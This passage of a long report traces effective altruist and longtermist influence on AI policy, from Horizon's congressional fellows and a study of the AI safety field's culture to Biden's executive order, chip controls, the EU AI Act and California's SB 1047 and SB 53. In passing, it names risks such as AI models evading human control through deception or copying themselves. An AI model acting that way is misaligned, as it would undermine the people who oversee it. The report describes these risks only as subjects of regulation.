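Blumenthal's office attracted particular attention because he and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Several researchers at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy also favoured licences.

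In the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that the network was turning Congress towards speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Raji also argued that a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because only a few companies could afford to comply with it.

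Two specialists in government ethics objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests. He saw the programme as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where it came from.

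Stretton's description of the fellows as industry staff depended on the funder's close links to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny had just become an Anthropic trustee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led an investment in Moskovitz's company Asana.

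Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still working for it as consultants. He would not say how much it had spent on fellows after the first $3 million. He denied that money motivated anyone involved, and argued that strict rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies most, because small start-ups build less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not test applicants for belief in long-term risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress.

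Zwetsloot's answer about screening fits the evidence only in a narrow sense. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but also stated that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A programme can refrain from testing applicants' beliefs and still attract mostly people who share the funder's concerns.

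Bordelon did not trace any clause of a bill to a fellow. Photographs showed two fellows at an Insight Forum, so they had access, but this doesn't prove that they influenced policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Heinrich's office said senior staff supervised its fellow and the senator made the decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had mostly worked on a law about science funding and semiconductors. These offices had reason to play down their fellows' work, so their statements don't settle how much influence the fellows had.

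The article's clearest example of an attempt to change legislation came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, and did not involve a Horizon fellow. In April 2023, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document was unfinished and that no funder influences its conclusions. Alstott later testified in the Senate, where Mitt Romney said the testimony had added to his fear of AI. Congress never passed the licensing plan.

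Other outlets repeated the story in stronger terms. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" in Washington. Horizon had listed its fellows and their placements on its website, where Bordelon found many of them. But a voter reading about Heinrich's or Blumenthal's AI proposals would have had no obvious way to learn who paid the senator's adviser. Skaggs's demand for full disclosure would have been reasonable even if every fellow had been neutral.

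### The follow-up in 2025

Two years later, Republicans controlled Congress and the fellowship was still running. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) found that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and the conservative Heritage Foundation. It also found that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, four times the original grant.

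The newspaper's main example was export controls that restrict sales of advanced computer chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, and another at the Commerce Department had researched them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

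The profiles are better evidence than anything Politico had, because Horizon itself said that a fellow had worked in support of a particular policy. But they don't show that she changed that policy. National security hawks wanted the same export controls for their own reasons, and a fellow on a committee that already favours the controls will naturally spend her time supporting them. Horizon told the newspaper that host offices decide what fellows do and that it takes no policy positions. A person close to the institute said that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

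### A community and its vocabulary

Reporters followed the money and the jobs, while Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, most of whom she had worked with at Princeton, wanted to know how the people involved came to share a way of thinking. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common methods for deciding what is true. The researchers began in 2022 by looking at who received money from the FTX Future Fund, as Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. They then examined four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

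A typical recruit in their account studies computer science, joins a student group and reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The recruit follows debates on the forums, takes career advice and ends up at an AI company, reading safety papers in the evening. Ahmed told Overthink that many members had studied computing, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and that the usual reading list also included *The Precipice* and MacAskill's books. Members often post research on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they believe there is little time. Career advisers and fellowships then help spread these members across companies, universities and policy organisations.

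Forecasting gives members a common way to argue about questions that nobody can test yet. They put probabilities and dates on events such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most mental work as well as people. Prizes reward them for improving those estimates. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), for example, the fund published its probability of an existential catastrophe if someone developed AGI by 2070, and offered prizes for arguments that would move the figure far enough up or down. The fund was a major donor paying people to prove it wrong, which a closed sect would not do. But it chose the questions, and it recommended background reading by Karnofsky, Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, all of whom took the danger seriously.

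Ahmed and her colleagues argue that this combination of moral commitment and shared methods has helped the community's claims to spread. The spread is visible in the language of industry leaders and politicians. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI", which senior figures at the leading AI companies signed. That autumn, Hendrix recalled, Schumer asked participants at one of his forums for their "p(doom)", a term from online AI debates for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

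Journalism is another route. Shazeda Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropists fund journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the safety field. She worries that readers will take these people's views for an expert consensus.

The study has several limits. Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community, so they did not compare it closely with others that also have favourite books, friends in government and specialised terms, such as academic economists or the field of AI ethics. Their method can show how members recruit and persuade each other, but it can't measure how much members changed what any government did. The journal's review process was also unusual. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue with Jacob Metcalf,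 told Hendrix that its contributors had reviewed each other's papers, many of which had struggled to find a publisher. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had objected to some of the papers as too negative or too general. The editors saw this as resistance to criticism of powerful people, though some of the objections may have been sound.

Some later writers share the study's worry about insularity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites it as evidence that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. It proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by building a separate intellectual world, but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. But *Big Picture AI Safety*, which is based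 on interviews with 17 specialists, reports more opposition than its author expected to the standard view that AI systems might seize control. The sample is small, though Rethink Priorities' survey also found effective altruists divided over strong longtermism.

Talk of AI risk can put the subject on the political agenda without producing a law. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a degree in computer science, said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House's task force on AI, he told Politico that being scared of advanced models was not enough, and that before he could legislate he needed to know exactly which threat or harm a law would prevent (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, 2024).

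### How the network compares with industry lobbying

Lieu's tone changed during a lobbying campaign against strict rules for advanced models. IBM and Meta led the campaign, and the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch took part. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also copied the fellowship model by giving substantial support to a special group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Congress.

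The two sides' spending is hard to compare because the available figures cover different activities. In its federal disclosures for 2023, Meta reported spending about $19 million on lobbying, on every subject from privacy to tax. OpenAI, which was new to Washington, reported less than $300,000. Horizon, the network's best-known programme, received $11.8 million that year from its main donor, Good Ventures, but it also places fellows outside Congress. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships.

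These figures leave out a lot on both sides. Lobbying disclosures don't include advertising, most grants to think tanks, or the time chief executives spend with senators. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI in those years was far larger than Horizon's budget, but much of it went to laboratories and training programmes that have no contact with senators. The philanthropic network also benefited from concentrating on a few issues. Horizon's AI fellows could spend all their time on AI, while Meta's lobbyists had to defend the company's whole business.

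The network looks much larger when compared with the civil rights and consumer groups that wanted Congress to address present harms. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji told Bordelon that this loose alliance could not match the money or coordination of the organisations that Open Philanthropy supported.

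The AI industry did not always oppose the network. Altman urged Congress to license the developers of advanced AI, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that licensing would look like picking winners. Anthropic was the company with the closest personal ties to Open Philanthropy, and critics thought those ties would produce the licensing policy that Clark publicly opposed.

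Large companies have often won when they opposed a measure that the network favoured. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress dropped it from the final text in December 2025. By then Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million to spend on electing politicians who favour light regulation of AI.

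## Which AI policies show its influence?

By 2023 people connected to effective altruism had money, trained staff and access to officials in Washington and London, but a group can have all of these and still change nothing. A measure shows longtermist influence if it passes a test with three parts:

- *People*: people with longtermist ties took part in making it.
- *Text*: it contains proposals that those people had put forward.
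- *Difference*: the outcome would probably have been different without them.

A tie means that someone has publicly supported longtermist ideas or works for an organisation that longtermist donors fund. A tie is weak evidence of what the person believes. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security. Anyone who had worked in the field for long had therefore probably dealt with them.

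Whether the effective altruism network changed a policy is the hardest part to establish, because other forces were pushing governments in the same direction. After the release of ChatGPT, officials could try the technology for themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, began to warn that AI might escape human control. Security officials worried about China, companies lobbied for rules they could accept, and polls showed that voters were nervous about AI. The most useful evidence is therefore an unusual policy detail that few people outside the network had proposed, or a comparison with a government that acted without the network's help.

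In the table, "strong" means documents or participants' own accounts clearly support the point. "Moderate" means the evidence is indirect or a rival explanation fits about as well, and "weak" means a rival explanation fits better.

| Measure | People | Text | Difference | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Strong | Strong | Weak | No leading company made the pause it demanded |
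| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Strong | Strong | Moderate | No legal force |
| Bletchley summit and UK institute | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | The institute still tests models |
| Threshold in Biden's executive order | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| US chip controls on China | Strong | Moderate | Weak | In force, with exceptions |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | In force |
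| California's SB 1047 | Strong | Strong | Strong | The governor vetoed it in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The open letters of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It also called for regulators dedicated to AI, official tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, independent audits, and liability for harm. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

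The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first learned of the letter when they were asked to sign it. The letter therefore came from people close to the longtermist network. No leading lab met its main demand for a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company that July.

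The institute claimed some indirect success, such as UNESCO's use of the letter to press its member states for faster work on AI ethics. It had an obvious interest in claiming this. Two of the letter's demands, reports on large computing clusters and work on watermarks for AI-generated content, appeared in Biden's executive order seven months later. But AI companies had promised the White House in July to work on watermarks, so the letter was not the only possible origin of that provision.

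The letter also raised concerns other than extinction, asking whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs. It cited a well-known paper by critics of large language models alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It expressed hope for a "flourishing future" but made no argument based on how many people might live in it.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement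 on the rationalist forum LessWrong, expressed the hope that existential risk from AI would become a more acceptable subject for mainstream debate.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in her State of the Union address in September 2023. This is an unusually clear case of a small non-profit's wording reaching a head of government or the equivalent.

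How much difference the statement made is harder to judge. Its authority came from its signatories, and two of them, Hinton and Bengio, were already warning the public independently. Price (2024) points out in *Big bang, low bar* that many leading scientists in academia and industry share the concern, and that Russell is "a long way from the fringes". Price helped to found Cambridge's centre on existential risk, so he is a participant in the debate, but the signatures support his point. The company chiefs who signed may also have had commercial motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the warning was a marketing ploy, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Without the statement, officials would still have heard warnings about extinction from AI that summer, though probably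 later and in a less quotable form.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and other immediate risks. The release also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. The sentence that people signed did not mention any of these risks or harms, or future generations.

### Bletchley and the British institute

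Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". In June he announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. His government had also created a taskforce on advanced AI with an initial £100 million, and at the time of the summit turned it into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

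People with longtermist ties were prominent in the taskforce and the institute. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with long-standing connections to effective altruism, sat on the taskforce's advisory board with Bengio. The taskforce's early partners included the Center for AI Safety. Jade Leung, who had helped build GovAI at Oxford and then worked at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. These were technical and managerial jobs with real responsibility, so the evidence of influence through staffing is stronger here than for Washington's congressional fellows.

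The Bletchley Declaration, signed by the EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, gives a more mixed picture. The signatories warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, which had been priorities of the safety field for years, but also listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy as needing attention. Civil-society groups still protested that the summit ignored present harms, because its programme concentrated on frontier models.

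Sunak had his own reasons to hold an AI summit, and might well have done so even if there had been no longtermists. Britain had left the EU and wanted a field in which it could lead, Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and a summit on frontier models suited the companies whose chiefs had just visited him. He would have been less likely to build an institute staffed by specialists who could test models for dangerous capabilities, because most people with that expertise had come through the AI safety field. The network's influence is easiest to see in what the institute could do within months of opening.

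In February 2025 Labour ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images. The institute therefore still deals with some present harms, and a government with no evident attachment to longtermism has chosen to keep its original work.

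### Biden's executive order and the 10²⁶ threshold

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to an AI model. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody can yet be sure what the model will be able to do.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government how they protected certain models from theft and to give it the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set different criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data.

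Six weeks earlier, Jeff Alstott of RAND, another recipient of Open Philanthropy's grants, had suggested the same figure of 10²⁶ to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six proposals. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, later claimed in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that the order captured all six (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Comparing the proposals with the order shows a less complete match.

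| Alstott's proposal | The order |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters should report them, secure them, and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Owners had to report large clusters. The Commerce Department had to propose identity checks for foreign customers only |
| Developers should keep models above 10²⁶ operations secure during and after training | Developers had to report their security measures above the same figure |
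| Independent assessors should examine these models at each stage, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers had to report test results. The order created no power to stop a release |
| Companies and government should have a safe harbour in which to share safety problems | The order's section on safety and security contained no safe harbour |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and gene-making machines should verify their customers | Officials had to write a framework that encouraged sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers would have to buy from sellers who followed it |
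| Sellers should screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease | The framework covered screening of sequences, but the order set no length |

The order used weaker versions of most of the proposals and left out the one that would have restrained companies most. Alstott had compared his assessments to the government's review of rocket launches, under which officials can refuse permission, but Biden's officials only asked for information.

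Other evidence also supports RAND's part in the drafting. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and Politico later reported that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety and security. Cruz is a hostile source who treated the whole order as a plan to control speech and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. But RAND disputed only the extent of its help, which a spokesperson described as initial recommendations for some provisions.

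The matching number is good evidence of a common origin, though it does not show who thought of it first. If RAND was already advising the White House in September, Alstott may have been describing an idea that officials had already discussed with him. Other provisions have a clearer history outside RAND. Nevo told VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre had known about the order, and that the order's rules on protecting model weights followed voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House months earlier.

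The order's definition of a dangerous model shows the AI safety field's concerns most clearly. It covered models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The order also required developers to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself. Security officials had worried about the first two dangers for years, but few people outside the AI safety field had pressed governments to prepare for models that evade human control.

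The same document also gave considerable attention to present harms. Biden's opening paragraph named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation before national security, and his eight guiding principles included support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The first four sections, which cover the purpose, principles, definitions and safety rules, do not mention future generations. The justification they give is the security, economy and society of the United States today.

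President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. His administration's later actions are the closest thing to a test of whether the policy needed longtermists. His advisers had attacked Biden's safety measures as burdensome and had no wish to please effective altruists. Yet in May, Fortune (2026) reported that they were close to adopting many of Biden's policies, after Anthropic's model Mythos had exposed alarming weaknesses in software. They even considered a licensing regime for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

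According to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, were among those who lobbied against the stricter draft of Trump's AI executive order, although many of Trump's supporters favoured regulation. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). It calls for a classified process to decide which models count as covered frontier models, based on their ability in cyber operations (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety.

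This history suggests that fear of hackers alone can lead a government to give frontier models special treatment. It also suggests that the 2023 order was probably distinctive in requiring reports, using computation as the trigger, and addressing loss of control, all before a model had caused an emergency. However, Trump's officials inherited ideas and testing methods that people in the network had spent years developing, so their decisions were not entirely independent of it.

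### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Most commentators saw this as ordinary rivalry between great powers. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) disagreed, claiming that public documents showed that longtermists were key players in the decision. A second Jacobin article by the same writer, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, argued that the controls showed every sign of careful direction by CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded.

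The evidence about people is good. Matheny, CSET's founder, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses official records to show that Matheny recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Buchanan remained a Georgetown employee, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly for his salary. The news outlet Semafor has called him one of the main architects of the chip restrictions. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had obeyed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

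CSET's researchers had also written in detail about how the United States could use its hold on the chip supply chain, but others had proposed or taken similar measures. The Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the government to tighten controls on chip-making equipment. Matheny was one of its fifteen commissioners, but the others included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

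*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt's philanthropic organisation indirectly paid people working in Biden's White House science office, including the office's future chief of staff. If paying officials' salaries is evidence of influence, it is evidence of Schmidt's influence as well as Moskovitz's.

The Examiner also suspects a financial motive, because Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls. American AI companies do benefit if Chinese rivals cannot buy the best chips, but Nvidia, then much larger than Anthropic, lost sales and opposed the controls. The Examiner concedes that donors often fund people who already agree with them.

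The officials justified the controls on national security grounds that don't depend on longtermism. The Commerce Department cited advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, which include the ongoing surveillance of Chinese citizens. Matheny told a Senate subcommittee that AI-designed cyberweapons and bioweapons kept him awake at night, and that he feared hostile users would use stolen American models or American chips to build systems capable of designing them (Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Someone with no views about the far future could have given the same testimony. CSET's alumni probably affected the timing and technical detail of the controls, since they knew the supply chain better than most officials, but the case that they caused the policy is weak.

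The Examiner also states that Trump rescinded the rule restricting chip exports, which could mislead readers. In May 2025 his administration withdrew a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The earlier controls on China stayed in place, though Trump has made exceptions to them. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

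### Europe's rules on systemic risk

The original draft of the EU's AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It put strict duties on AI in hiring, credit, policing and similar areas, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, adds a category of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

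The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known organisations in the field, lobbied for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose systems and listed the Act among the measures it had supported. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that longtermists want the opposite of a law with concrete rules for today's AI. That may be true of some longtermists, but the institute wanted such a law to cover more systems.

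CEPS also concludes that alarm about superintelligence did not sway European regulators, and notes with relief that the Act does not mention human extinction. The word is absent, but the fear of extinction did have some influence on the final text. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves and problems of control and alignment with human intent among the risks that a systemic model might pose, alongside bias, discrimination and disinformation. The legal definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and does not distinguish between people alive now and people in the future.

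European governments began adding general-purpose systems to their drafts of the AI Act in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Once ChatGPT appeared, they could hardly leave its underlying model out of the law. The main opposition came from France, Germany and Italy, which resisted binding rules in November 2023, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. Members of the European Parliament insisted on some obligations, and the systemic-risk category was the compromise. Since the Parliament had its own reasons for refusing to exempt the most powerful models, the EU would probably have regulated them in some form even without the safety field's influence. The field's contribution is more visible in the kind of duties the Act imposes, especially tests for dangerous capabilities.

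That contribution grew when the Commission organised the drafting of a code of practice to explain the duties. Bengio was one of the experts who led the work. The final code, published in July 2025, asks developers of the largest models to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

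### The American state laws

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of influence. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored it, which in California means that an outside group helps to develop a bill's text and campaigns for it. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down, and submit to audits. The state could have sued them over *critical harms*, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

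Few legislators anywhere had proposed this combination of duties, which closely followed the safety field's concerns. The bill's other sponsors included Economic Security Action California, which works on economic inequality, and the youth organisation Encode Justice, whose founder had begun by campaigning against the use of algorithms in bail decisions. In October 2023 Encode had joined the Future of Life Institute in a letter that asked for rules on both present harms and emerging threats. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill. But its central ideas came from AI safety, and without that field California would probably have had no such bill in 2024.

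California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of longtermist influence on a policy's text. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by cost and size, so it could miss a small model used in a dangerous setting and burden a large one that did basic tasks.

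Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. They recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of dangerous incidents. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed this advice and dropped the earlier bill's liability provisions. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns.

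One of SB 53's sponsors was the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had written the doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future. This is an unusually direct personal link between longtermist philosophy and a statute, but we can't tell from it how much he shaped the statute. Li's group made a respectable case for the bill's main features, and Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, already published plans of the kind the bill requires. Large companies can accept a law that requires what they already do much more easily than one that exposes them to lawsuits.

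New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had more in common with SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 before she signed it that December. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators also took up frontier models, in SB 315. Each new state can copy more from earlier states, so its decision is weaker evidence that longtermists persuaded anyone there. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

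SB 53 does little about biased hiring software or fraud. California deals with such matters in other laws. In the same session, for example, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children. The gap in SB 53 matters most if legislators would otherwise have used the time to write stronger rules on present harms.

The law's definition of catastrophe also includes disasters that would be negligible by the arithmetic in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, if they involve, for example, help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

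## Why did "effective altruist" become a political accusation?

In 2021, people who knew the term "effective altruist" mostly took it to mean someone who gave a lot of money to malaria charities. By September 2026, the Trump administration was using it as an insult for people who wanted to slow down AI, some of whom had never belonged to the movement. The change began with a fraud unrelated to AI policy, but most of the term's present meaning came from later quarrels inside the technology industry.

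### FTX, OpenAI and the accelerationists

Until November 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was the movement's most famous success. He had set out to earn as much as possible and give it away, an idea effective altruists then promoted. That month his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and he received a 25-year sentence (Yáñez-Richards, EFE, 2026).

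Critics thought the movement's reasoning was dangerous because a person who judges actions by their expected value might decide that fraud is worthwhile if the money goes to good causes. MacAskill replied at the time that effective altruists had always stressed honesty and ordinary moral limits. Bankman-Fried may not have believed the movement's reasoning. According to The New Republic, he admitted to a journalist after the collapse that his altruism had been a cover for seeking wealth and power. If so, the movement's fault was lending him its reputation rather than persuading him that fraud was justified.

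People still associate the movement with the scandal. In November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* reported an uproar after Manifund, a fundraising body close to effective altruism, hired Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

On 17 November 2023, a year after the collapse, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors responsible had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner worked at CSET and had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and both women left the board.

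Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed a very valuable company out of fear of a hypothetical danger, though the evidence for that motive is thin. The other two directors had no prominent role in the movement, and Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Lawyers who reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. But the story spread long before the lawyers finished, and it portrayed effective altruists as people who would use a board seat to stop AI.

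Opponents already had a rival philosophy. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argued that people would die if AI were slowed and that letting this happen was a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" with sustainability and tech ethics among the ideas he blamed for demoralising society, grouping AI safety with AI ethics although their advocates often quarrel. He also praised the founders of *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism. Its supporters want society to develop technology as fast as possible, and trust markets more than regulators to deal with the harm. Like Bostrom, Andreessen counted the lives that a bad policy would lose, but he thought the danger came from delaying technology.

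In 2024 this quarrel reached California's legislature in the fight over SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, so opponents could attack it as the project of a sect. That description fit the sponsor better than it fit some other supporters, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* noted that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz then backed Donald Trump in that year's presidential election. After winning, Trump made another investor, David Sacks, his adviser on AI.

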